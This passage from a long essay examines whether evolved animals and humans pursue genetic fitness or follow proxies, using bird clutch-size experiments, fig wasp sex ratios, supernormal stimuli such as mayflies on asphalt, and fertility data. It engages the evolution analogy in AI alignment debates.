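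Raising a larger brood may also reduce the parents' later breeding. Serge Daan, Cor Dijkstra and their colleagues added chicks to the nests of Dutch kestrels. The enlarged broods produced more fledglings, but the parents were less likely to survive to breed again. When the researchers added the parents' expected future young to the value of the current brood, the total was highest at about the number of eggs the kestrels had laid.

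This moves the optimum in the earlier formula. Suppose that a parent that raises b chicks has 2 − 0.2b surviving young in later years. Over its lifetime, a parent that lays five eggs then has 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5 surviving young, and one that lays four has 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6. A researcher who counted only this year's young would conclude that a bird laying four was making a mistake.

This kind of explanation is easy to abuse, because someone who believes that birds lay the best number of eggs can always blame a bad result on a harm nobody has measured. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, tested the most popular candidate, reduced parental survival, with 58 estimates from brood manipulations and 20 from natural variation. Birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better, so experiments are needed to isolate the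 effect of raising more chicks. For a parent with a 50% chance of surviving the year, adding a chick lowered that chance to about 48.7% on average, an effect not clearly different from zero.

With such a small drop in the parent's survival, larger clutches would usually increase fitness, so Winder and colleagues infer that birds underproduce. But with a drop three times as large, which is near the edge of their margin of error, larger clutches reduced fitness in almost every case they modelled. They also assume that any other harms from larger clutches matter less than the drop in the parent's survival, and the underweight chicks are a reason to doubt that.

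The harm to parents from raising a larger brood can also depend on conditions that an experiment may not include. *Reproductive effort and future parental competitive ability* describes an experiment on great tits that varied brood size and local competition. Parents with enlarged broods survived less well only where competition was high, and the effect appeared after midwinter, long after the young had left. Overall, clutch size probably tracks fitness within an egg or two, but the evidence is much weaker than for wasps because nobody can list all the ways a larger clutch reduces fitness.

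### Tracking fitness without representing it

A wasp can get close to the best share of sons for both two mothers and four by laying ten sons first, then daughters until there is no more room. A good match in both cases therefore doesn't show that she counts the mothers and works out the answer.

Suppose that a fig has room for 100 eggs, which the mothers share equally, and that each mother lays 10 sons and fills the rest of her space with daughters. A lone mother has 90 daughters, so 10% of her offspring are sons. With two mothers, each has 40 daughters and 20% sons. With four, each has 15 daughters and 40% sons. These percentages are close to both the predicted and the typical values for fig wasps, even though the rule doesn't involve other mothers, inbreeding or grandchildren.

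Many fig wasps seem to do something like this. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (2015), Wang, Sun and colleagues let mothers of five species lay eggs for an hour and then killed them. Between 66% and 70% of the eggs were male, compared with 14–21% for mothers that laid for their whole lives. In *Sex ratio in two species of Pegoscapus wasps* (2009), Ramírez-Benavides, Monge-Nájera and Chavarría studied two Costa Rican species. They found that each extra mother added a constant number of males to the fig, and they reject models in which wasps do mathematical calculations.

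The rule can't be the whole explanation for every species. Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which each mother has more sons when other mothers are present. In two species, researchers put a second wasp in the fig but prevented her from producing offspring, by cutting off her egg-laying organ in one species and irradiating her in the other. The first wasp still had more sons. In the species used in the irradiation study, a mother responded to a second wasp that arrived within half an hour but not to one that arrived four hours later. This is facultative adjustment, but the mother is responding to the other wasp's presence rather than to the competition her own sons will face, since the second wasp had no sons.

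*Nasonia* also relies on cues. Shuker and West (2004), in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, separated the effect of other females from the effect of their eggs. Eggs already in the pupa were the main cause of the shift towards sons, and the presence of other females mattered less. Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues, in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, used genetic markers to work out which female had laid which eggs in the wild. A female's share of sons depended on how many eggs she had laid in a pupa compared with the other females that used it. The number of females on the whole patch had no direct effect.

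Females don't adjust their sex ratios for relatedness either. Two sisters laying together ought to have fewer sons than two strangers, because each sister's sons compete with her nephews for mates. Shuker, Reece and colleagues found no such change in two experiments, and no consistent effect in a meta-analysis of other species (*Wasp sex ratios when females on a patch are related*, 2004). A female who has mated with her brother should also favour daughters, because they are more closely related to her than usual, but *Kin discrimination and sex ratios in a parasitoid wasp* reports that *Nasonia* females don't do this.

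Other wasps do respond to kinship, so selection can produce such a response. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, cite experiments on bethylid wasps, which guard their broods, in which the sex ratio depended on both the number of mothers and whether they were sisters. Shuker and colleagues suggest that in *Nasonia*, selection for a response to kinship may be too weak, or the females may have conflicting interests.

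An animal that represented and pursued inclusive fitness would use anything it could learn about relatedness whenever relatedness mattered. *Nasonia* instead has separate responses to particular cues, and each response is only as good as the link between its cue and fitness in the wasps' past. Laying sons first has the same limitation. With eight mothers in the imaginary fig, this rule produces 80% sons when the best share is about 42%, and real fig wasps do produce too many sons when researchers crowd them beyond natural numbers. The next generation would be better off if mothers noticed the problem and laid more daughters, but the rule does not depend on how the next generation fares.

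These experiments show that a wasp can come within a few per cent of the optimum with no concept of fitness. Good performance is therefore not proof that selection instilled its objective, and we cannot assume that an animal without that concept will perform badly. A rule such as laying sons first probably also takes much less of a wasp's genome to encode than Hamilton's formula would.

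## Finding the conditions under which evolved drives fail

Laying sons first works for fig wasps but fails when researchers crowd too many mothers into a fig. Other evolved drives can fail in the same way. An animal responds to a cue it can detect, and the response spread because the cue used to go along with higher fitness. If the cue stops predicting fitness, the animal keeps responding to it.

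A liking for sweetness shows how this works. Suppose that a nourishing sweet food is worth 10 units to an animal, a sweet food without nourishment is worth nothing, and eating either costs 1 in time and effort. If p is the share of sweet foods that nourish, the average payoff from eating one is

10p − 1

Where 90% of sweet things are ripe fruit, the payoff is 8. If artificial sweeteners reduce that share to 5%, the payoff is −0.5. The animal likes sweetness as much as before, because its taste receptors respond to the molecule on the tongue, not to the share of sweet things that are fruit.

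The payoff stays positive until p falls to 0.1, so a cue can become much less reliable before it is harmful to follow. A drive can also fail while its cue remains accurate. If food is so plentiful that a nourishing sweet food is worth only 1, the payoff at p = 0.9 is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A well-fed person eating real sugar is closer to this second case.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on their parent's yellow bill, which makes the parent regurgitate food. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of various colours to find out which features of the bill set off the pecking.

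Tinbergen's study is famous for showing that chicks prefer red, but in the original data they pecked more at a black patch. He blamed his procedure, because he had presented the red model more often than the others, and he later adjusted his figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment both as he had done it and as he later described it, with every model shown equally often. Red again failed to come first in the original design, but it came first when the models were shown equally often. The chicks had lost interest in red because they saw it too often. Tinbergen's correction was about right, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified it. In an essay whose abstract his former student Machteld (2013) reprints, Carel ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's accounts moved away from the data over the years.

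In 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip drew more pecks than a model of a gull's head. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

Tinbergen and Perdeck did no statistical tests, but Ross-Smith (2009) did in *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, which studied a closely related species. Chicks pecked the rod an average of 20.9 times in 30 seconds, compared with 10.4 times for an ordinary head model. Ross-Smith also tested head models with one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the count to 17.1 and red colouring to 13.9, while extra length or thinness made almost no difference. The four increases add up to 10.9 pecks, close to the gap of 10.5 between the rod and the ordinary head. We would expect this if chicks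 respond to each feature separately and don't compare the whole object with an image of a parent.

The effect is famous, but it varied between tests. In another of Ross-Smith's tests, where most of the models had at least three of the rod's features, the chicks pecked the ordinary head almost as often as the rod (20.1 pecks against 22.0). She suspects that having so many attractive models made the chicks peck more overall.

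It is also unclear what a chick takes the rod to be. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it resembled the parent's bill seen from below, but chicks pecked at Ross-Smith's model of that view no more than at a model of the side view. The rod might instead resemble a worm. In an earlier study that she cites, chicks called at lifelike heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods, as if the rods were food. Or the preference might be a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. Whatever the cause, gull colonies don't contain striped red rods, so the preference would not have harmed the chicks that had it.

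### Beer bottles and asphalt roads

Discarded beer bottles accidentally became a supernormal stimulus for males of the jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with the bottles, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

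Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted them and stayed until the researchers removed them (quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name*, 2013). One male held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles were dry, so beer wasn't the attraction (WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name*, 2013). In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting from small bumps on it. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) list size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture as the cues by which males judge a mate. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the test didn't vary these features separately.

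The evidence for mayflies is much better. Mayflies develop in water, and the adults live only briefly and must lay their eggs in water. Light reflected from a water surface is polarized, which means its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, in this case horizontally. Many water insects use this light to find water.

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, studied a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where mayflies mated and laid eggs on the dry asphalt. They spread sheets of different materials on the road, changed the order at random, and counted how many insects landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

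Kriska and colleagues then ruled out the alternatives to polarization:

- The black and white plastic were the same material, so they should have smelled the same.
- The sheets didn't differ in temperature.
- Matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic but attracted almost no mayflies.
- The black plastic itself stopped attracting them when the researchers held it upright, which makes its reflected light vibrate vertically.

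Surfaces that polarized light more strongly also attracted more mayflies. About 55% of the light from the black plastic was polarized, compared with 15% for a slightly shiny black cloth and 3% for a white one. In ten counts on another evening, these surfaces drew 217, 38 and 3 mayflies.

Dry asphalt scored about 31%. Its polarization was consistently horizontal, while the creek's varied from place to place because of ripples. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any she lays on the road die. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a road can attract even females that start out over water. After mating, they fly upstream along the creek, and where a bridge crosses it, they may turn off and follow the asphalt.

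### Sugar and sweeteners

Humans have made their own supernormal stimuli. Sucralose, the energy-free sweetener in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar by weight. Bodies have other ways of detecting energy, so people who consume it don't necessarily starve, though the invented payoffs above might suggest they would.

Experiments on mice show one condition under which an evolved drive fails. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and their colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar water and water with an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Mice that could not taste sweetness also learned to prefer the sugar water, because sensors in the gut detect sugar and signal the brain.

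In a 2025 study led by Kathleen Page, 75 adults drank water, a sugary drink and a sucralose drink on different days. They were hungrier after the sucralose drink than after the sugary one, and about as hungry as after water, so the sweet taste alone had not satisfied them.

The effects of sweeteners on weight are small and disputed. A World Health Organization review in 2022 found that people in trials who used sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kilograms lighter on average than those who did not. Long-term observational studies instead linked sweeteners to obesity and diabetes, perhaps partly because people who are gaining weight switch to them. In 2023, the WHO advised against using sweeteners for weight control. In a European trial published in 2025, adults who had lost weight and then used products containing sweeteners for the rest of the year kept off about 1.6 kilograms more than those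 who avoided them.

These studies show that the liking for sweetness persists when the energy is missing. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction. None of the sweetness studies counted descendants, so they don't show whether liking sweetness now lowers fitness.

### When a trap is severe and when selection repairs it

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, proposed a common theory for cases like that of the mayflies. An ecological trap is a poor choice of habitat based on cues that used to indicate good habitat. An evolutionary trap is the same kind of mistake in any decision, including what to eat and whom to mate with. Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, linked traps to conditions unlike those a population has experienced before. A new object can carry an old cue, as with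 the bottle, or what the cue indicates can become less valuable, as with sugar for the well fed, or both.

How bad a trap is depends on the alternatives. Suppose an animal could eat a plain food with a payoff of 3. If 30% of sweet foods nourish, a sweet one has an average payoff of 2, so the animal loses only 1 by choosing it. If only 5% nourish, it loses 3.5. The animal's preferences also matter. An animal that likes both foods equally will eat the bad one about as often as it comes across it, but an animal that prefers the bad one will seek it out. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* warns most strongly about this second situation, in which animals may prefer the most dangerous option even though better ones are available.

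*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how animals often respond to something new in a way that suited the old conditions. Learning can free an individual from such a trap if the bad result follows soon enough. The mice in Zuker's laboratory adjusted within two days because sugar reached their gut soon after they drank. A mayfly can't adjust because she dies before her eggs would have hatched.

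Selection can repair the drive itself if some animals inherit a tendency to avoid the trap. Whether it does so in time depends on the size of the population. Suppose that trapped animals leave 0.8 offspring each, that those with a rare variant leave 1.1, and that 1% carry the variant. A population of 10,000 shrinks to about 730 after 17 generations and then recovers, because most of the survivors carry the variant. A population of 500 shrinks to about 36, few enough that one bad winter could wipe it out. Schlaepfer and colleagues likewise warn that a trap can cause extinction if numbers fall too low before the population adapts.

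A mild trap is less dangerous, but selection is also slower to remove it because avoiding it brings little advantage. If a drive becomes useless rather than harmful, it may decay by chance. Cats, which eat almost nothing but meat, can't taste sugar because one of the genes for the sweet receptor no longer works.

### Butterflies that adapted and died out

Selection can also lead a population into danger even as it fits a drive better to present conditions. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, followed Edith's checkerspot butterflies for decades in an isolated meadow in Carson City, Nevada. The butterflies originally laid their eggs mainly on a small native plant, *Collinsia*, which often withered before the caterpillars finished feeding. Cattle ranching had brought in a European plantain that stayed green longer. In a 1982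 test, 24% of the young survived on the plantain, compared with 4% on *Collinsia*.

Preference for the plantain was strongly heritable, and selection acted quickly. About 7% of the females tested in 1982 preferred to lay eggs on it. By 1990 the figure was about 50%, and in 2005 and 2007 it was 100%.

The owners sold the meadow in late 2005 and grazing stopped. By March 2007, tall grass surrounded 96% of the plantains. Egg sites on these plants were more than 7°C cooler than those on plants in the open, a serious problem for insects that need warmth. Searches in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 found no butterflies. *Collinsia* still grew in drier places where the grass had little effect, so a population that still used both plants would probably have survived. Butterflies from elsewhere recolonized the meadow in 2013–14, and all nine groups of caterpillars that the researchers found were on *Collinsia*.

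Singer and Parmesan infer the cause of the extinction partly from other butterflies that died out when their habitat cooled. They note that the case doesn't fit the published definitions of a trap, because the plantain was the better plant when the preference evolved. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, they attribute the loss to people changing habitats faster than even these butterflies can evolve.

Keeping to *Collinsia* alone wouldn't have been safe either. After a severe frost in 1988, the butterflies survived only in a small sheltered area where *Collinsia* didn't grow. In *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, Singer and Parmesan (2019) describe another population of the species that did better on a new plant even though six of the butterflies' traits were poorly suited to that plant. An animal's current success therefore doesn't show how well its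 drives would work after the next change.

### Mistaken beliefs, wrong goals and bare rules

There are at least three ways to describe a male beetle trying to mate with a bottle. It may want a female and mistake the bottle for one, which would be an error of perception. It may want contact with something brown, shiny and bumpy, in which case it has what it wanted. Or it may have no goal, only a rule that links certain sights to certain movements.

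The argument from evolution depends on something like the second description. If the beetle has merely made a mistake, we learn little about its goals from the bottle, since even an animal that wanted to maximize its inclusive fitness could land on a convincing fake. But an animal with the right goal and a false belief should leave once it gets evidence of its mistake. The males stayed, as they would if they were following a bare rule. This counts against a simple error, but a male beetle may have no way of detecting that a mating has failed.

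The mice fall somewhere in between. They corrected their first choice using a sugar sensor in the gut, which is a better proxy for nourishment than taste but is still only a proxy for fitness.

People who buy diet drinks are the clearest case of a wrong goal, because they want the sweetness itself. They have not been deceived, since they usually know that the drink contains no sugar, and many buy it for that reason.

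Mayflies make it harder to blame the failures on how abstract or complicated fitness is. Water is concrete, and "lay your eggs in water" is a short instruction in English, yet mayflies also lay their eggs on asphalt and plastic sheeting, which polarize light horizontally as water does. Before these surfaces existed, a mayfly that sought horizontally polarized light would nearly always have found water, so being able to tell the difference would have given it little advantage.

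## Judging whether modern people pursue genetic fitness

People, unlike mayflies, can learn what selection favoured in their ancestors, which makes them the best test of the premise that organisms don't pursue inclusive fitness. However, writers on the subject have four different questions in mind:

- Do people want to spread their genes for its own sake?
- Do people want children?
- Do people behave so as to leave as many descendants as they can?
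- Do people belong to a numerous species?

A pessimist who asks about motives and a critic who counts the world's population can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts.

### Wanting fitness for its own sake

Soares tests whether people want to maximize their genetic fitness by imagining offers that a pure fitness maximizer would gladly accept. In one, a surgeon replaces your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that better serves its original function of picking safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the surgeon makes you more attractive to compensate. In another, you die now, and an entity made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Soares expects most of us to refuse both offers.

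The refusals show that people want other things besides fitness, but they don't show that people give fitness no weight. Similarly, a mother who refused to die and be replaced by a better mother would still love her children.

*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a thought experiment to separate caring about children from caring about genes. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It would make the person immune to every illness and add years of healthy life, without changing their personality or causing side effects. The supplement predicts that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would end up using it if it were cheap and reliable. If so, people like having children and families, and DNA matters to them only as a means to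 that.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies to the supplement's concession that people may care about passing on some of their traits. It argues that passing on traits is the same as spreading one's genes, because selection acts on heritable traits whatever molecule carries them. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and behaviour, so on this view they are at least partly aligned with what selection favours.

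The thought experiment doesn't say whether the new machinery stores the same variants as the old DNA and copies them into the patient's children, and the answer decides between these readings. If it does, the parents' heritable traits continue as before, and a parent who welcomes the treatment gives up nothing that counts as fitness in Hamilton's mathematics. But if every patient gets the same standard machinery, the parents could have a hundred grandchildren and pass nothing heritable to any of them. Enthusiasm for this second version would be much better evidence that people don't care about fitness, whether we define it by molecules or by traits.

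Adoption and donated eggs or sperm come close to the second version. People who become parents this way love their children, so parental love doesn't depend on shared genes. But many couples turn to a donor only after expensive attempts to conceive with their own eggs and sperm. They seem to have some preference for a genetic link, though it may be a preference for family resemblance or for doing what other families do. The wish for a child often outweighs this preference.

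In the comments on Soares's essay, Shoshannah Tekofsky reports knowing people, most of them women, who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. According to the book's supplement, a handful of people may care deeply about their genes, but some of them probably mainly enjoy beating the competition and would compete over children without DNA if such children became normal.

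### Wanting children

Far more people want children than want to spread their genes. Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that the desire for sex alone was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby needs years of care and parents who don't want it can let it die by neglecting it. Selection therefore also favoured a desire to have children and protect them. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78% had or wanted them.

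Contraception is the standard example of people not doing what selection favoured. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists it among the technologies that broke the link between our drives and fitness. Sotala replies that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers had to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, whereas farmers could put children to work.

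Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that this way of weighing still works as it always did. He also mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning us to the habits of foragers. If that is right, small modern families are not evidence that an old drive has failed.

However, as with birds' clutches, fewer births can mean more descendants. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace argues that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Suppose a forager with a toddler gives birth again. If she tries to keep both children, each has a 40% chance of surviving, so she can expect 0.8 survivors. If she gives up the newborn and the toddler's chance rises to 90%, she can expect 0.9, and she can have another baby when the toddler walks. Selection could have favoured infanticide of this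 kind. The practice shows that family limitation is old, but not that it reduced our ancestors' fitness.

Foragers had larger families than modern people do. Anthropologists disputed whether farmers had more children than foragers after a comparison published in 1988 found no clear difference. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) argued in *Is the Fertility of Agriculturalists Higher Than That of Nonagriculturalists?* that farmers did have more. The same team's averages from that year were about 5.6 births per woman for foragers and 6.6 for intensive farmers.

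For most of prehistory, many children died young and the population barely grew, so the average couple can have raised only about two children to adulthood, much like couples today. But many couples today could raise four or five and choose not to. We can check whether that choice leaves them with fewer descendants.

### Leaving as many descendants as possible

If everyone in a family has two children, the founder has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 great-grandchildren. If everyone has four, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Each great-grandchild inherits an eighth of the founder's genes on average, so the founder passes the equivalent of one full set of genes to that generation in the first case and eight in the second.

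Having a small family could still increase genetic fitness if the children went on to have enough children of their own. Parents who had two children instead of four would have more grandchildren if the extra money and attention more than doubled the number of children each child had. Biologists who think that modern fertility is adaptive have proposed something like this, usually suggesting that children from small families inherit more wealth or status, which helps them have more children.

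In most social species, high-ranking males have more offspring, and anthropologists have found the same in many traditional human societies. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining reviewed the evidence from modern urban populations and found that people with more wealth, success or measured aptitude had fewer children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining noted that sociobiologists most often cited this group in support of their theory. He called the pattern "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", because people who used their advantages to spread their genes would have more children than others.

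Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), looked for where the old link between status and offspring breaks. In a representative sample of French-Canadian men, status had no correlation with number of children. He then estimated the men's potential fertility from how often they had sex, and status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in that estimate. This is a correlation of nearly 0.8, which is very high for social data. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children if it weren't for contraception and monogamy.

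On this account, the men still achieved the proxy, sex, but not the reproductive success it once produced. But potential fertility is an estimate, not a count of children, and it assumes that people would have had as much sex without contraception. Some of the men and their partners would surely have been more careful.

More recent data make Vining's pattern look less general, mainly because they separate men from women. In 2022, Martin Kolk used Swedish registers to add up the income that people born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women, higher incomes went with fewer children in the older cohorts, but this gradually reversed in later ones. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies*, using a long-running American survey, also found that richer men had more children, while women with higher incomes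 tended to have fewer.

These correlations don't show which way the influence runs. Women may prefer to have children with men who earn well, or having children may lead fathers to work longer hours and mothers to earn less. A positive link between income and number of children also wouldn't mean that the rich are maximizing anything, since a millionaire with three children has more children than a poor man with two but could afford a dozen.

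### What small families do for later generations

The better test is whether people with small families end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and their colleagues tested this in 1995 with data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they didn't have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings. To maximize their number of grandchildren, the men would have needed larger families than they had.

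In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. The people in this group had 1.7 children on average, while their parents had 3.2.

People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families with seven or more, and they were much more likely to go to university. Social class mattered more, with an income gap of 0.77 standard deviations between the children of senior office workers or professionals and those of unskilled manual workers. A small family helped most when the parents were well off. Many of these advantages lasted for generations, though they generally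 weakened.

Neither a small family nor a high-status one increased later generations' reproductive success, which Goodman and colleagues measured by survival, marriage and number of children. To estimate each person's long-term fitness, they multiplied every living descendant's expected number of further children by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then added the results. A grandchild likely to have 1.6 more children added 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. The people with the most children tended to score highest. Smaller families thus meant wealthier but fewer descendants, as the title of the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) indicates.

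The study covers one country during an unusually safe and prosperous century. Inherited wealth might matter more to survival in a famine, and four generations is a short time in evolution. Still, it is hard to see how a couple could foresee such a disaster and plan for it by having two children instead of four.

In the comments on Soares's essay, Tekofsky defends small families as a choice of quality over quantity, which could serve fitness in the long run. A commenter called tailcalled answers that modern society is so safe that parents invest far more in quality than fitness would justify, and the Swedish result favours this view. Rob Bensinger also suggests a test of motives. If having many poor children turned out to be the best way to spread one's genes, a real maximizer would be strongly tempted to do it, and revulsion would be a strange reaction.

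*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) offers an explanation for why modern families are small. When all wealth is food, richer mothers are better fed and conceive sooner, so richer families automatically have more births. Money and land don't affect a mother's hormones in this way. Parents also evolved to invest more in their children when skills are valuable, as they were among hunters who took decades to reach their peak. In an economy where pay depends on schooling, that tendency leads parents to spend more on each child and want fewer children.

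The modern economy encourages people to put off having children while they study, find work and look for a suitable partner. Fertility falls with age, so some never have as many children as they wanted. Birth rates therefore understate how much people want children. Birth rates also reflect ambition and concern for one's children, traits that Kaplan and colleagues think used to promote fitness.

### Sperm and egg donation

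A man can have extra children at almost no expense by donating sperm, because other people will raise them. The book's supplement points out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people cared mainly about spreading their genes, donors would pay the banks, and men would compete to donate as hard as they compete for promotions or admission to elite universities. British clinics register fewer than a thousand new sperm donors a year, and many of them live abroad.

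A few men have shown how many children a modern man can have. In 2023, a court in The Hague banned Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who had fathered at least 550 children, from donating sperm to any more prospective parents. Each child has half his genes, so he has passed on the equivalent of at least 275 full sets, compared with one for a father of two. Even he may not have been pursuing genetic fitness itself, since his lawyer told the court that he wanted to help people have children.

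Men's preferences don't fully explain the scarcity of sperm donors. Many countries limit how many children or families one donor can have, and banks turn some applicants away. Allan Pacey and his colleagues studied 11,712 men who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States, and reported in 2023 that fewer than 4% became donors. But more than half of the applicants dropped out of their own accord, and most men never apply at all.

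Women could also have far more children than they do. Ben Pace, another commenter on Soares's essay, imagines a woman who stores her eggs and pays other women to carry the pregnancies. He guesses that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way. He expects that in a world of fitness maximizers, rich women would pay for thousands of pregnancies and poor women would spend much of their lives pregnant for money.

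Tekofsky objects that anyone who tried this would face a backlash, and that the children might suffer for it too. These risks could deter even a woman who wanted as many descendants as possible. Fear of a backlash explains less about why men don't donate sperm, since an ordinary donor attracts little public attention. And if people did want to maximize their descendants, it isn't clear why they would all disapprove of large-scale paid surrogacy instead of competing for access to it.

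### Belonging to a numerous species

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks that focusing on individuals misses the point. There are more than 8 billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell estimates that humans have been more than four orders of magnitude more successful than expected for a great ape, which is about right. He thinks it doesn't matter what people think about as long as the species is this successful, and he suspects that an ape built to think only about fitness would have been a poor design.

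Cannell adds an argument from the fossil record. If intelligence usually destroyed the link between an animal's drives and its reproduction, some earlier species might have built cities and then died out because its members stopped having young. We have found no such ruins. This is weak evidence, because we know of no other species that built cities. Cannell also recognizes that we could only be asking the question in a world where our own species had survived.

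The main objection in the comments is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to total numbers. One commenter imagines a gene that slightly reduces its carriers' own reproduction while slightly raising everyone's, carriers included. The gene would make the species more numerous but would still die out. Another commenter replies that relative frequency also gives absurd results, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a complete success if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell thinks competition between populations weeds out genes that spread at the species' expense. His critics answer that this competition is far weaker than selection within a population.

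The critics describe selection more accurately, as the example of bushes that evolved trunks also showed. Cannell can reasonably reply that his comparison with AI doesn't depend on which account is right, since humanity has done well by either measure so far. But population size is weak evidence of what people pursue. The world's population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8.2 billion in 2024, while the number of births per woman fell by more than half. The population grew because far fewer children died and because large generations born earlier had reached childbearing age.

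According to the United Nations' 2024 projections, women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was 0.75 children per woman, and if it stayed there, 100 South Koreans would have about five great-grandchildren in total.

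*The Evolution Argument Sucks* doubts that people with a stronger urge to reproduce would have done better. Interests other than children led to industry, which led to the population explosion, so an ancestor obsessed with babies might have had fewer descendants alive today. A commenter considers this impossible to test and prefers to look at births, where people do much better than chance but much worse than the optimum. The two claims are compatible, because our ancestors' mixture of interests may have worked better than an obsession with babies, while people today may still be having far fewer children than they could raise.

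### Selection for the wish to have children

Cannell is also optimistic because selection can correct a failure. He notes that some people, such as nobles concerned with their bloodlines, consciously try to have many descendants. If everyone else had too few children, genes that encourage this attitude would spread. Tekofsky makes a similar prediction about contraception. When sex reliably led to babies, selection could act on the sex drive, but once people can have sex without having babies, it acts more directly on how much they want children.

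Some evidence suggests that there are inherited differences selection could act on. In 2001, Joseph Rodgers, Hans-Peter Kohler and their colleagues published a study of Danish twins born in the 1950s, a generation that had access to modern contraception. They estimated that genes had a moderate influence on how many children people had and a stronger influence on how early they first tried to have a child. Some of the same genetic influences affected both. Trying early is only a rough sign of wanting children, but it reflects that desire more directly than the number of births does.

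How fast the desire for large families spreads depends on how faithfully children inherit it. Suppose 10% of people want large families and have three children per couple, while everyone else has 1.8. If children always shared their parents' preference, the group wanting large families would grow to 59% of the population in five generations. If inheritance were so weak that the genes involved gained only 5% relative to alternative variants each generation, they would take about 45 generations, or more than a thousand years, to reach half the population. Culture can easily change birth rates faster than that, in either direction, as it has since 1950.

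Even if natural selection succeeded completely, it would give people a stronger desire for children rather than a desire for fitness. Parents in such a population might have six children each and still be happy to replace their DNA with the standard machinery, because nothing in their history would have selected against people willing to do so.

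## Explaining why selection produced proxies

Selection has produced proxies for fitness in wasps, mayflies, mice and people, which suggests a common cause. Some proposed explanations treat proxies as a flaw that selection could not remove, and others treat them as the best design for an animal with limited knowledge.

### Executing adaptations

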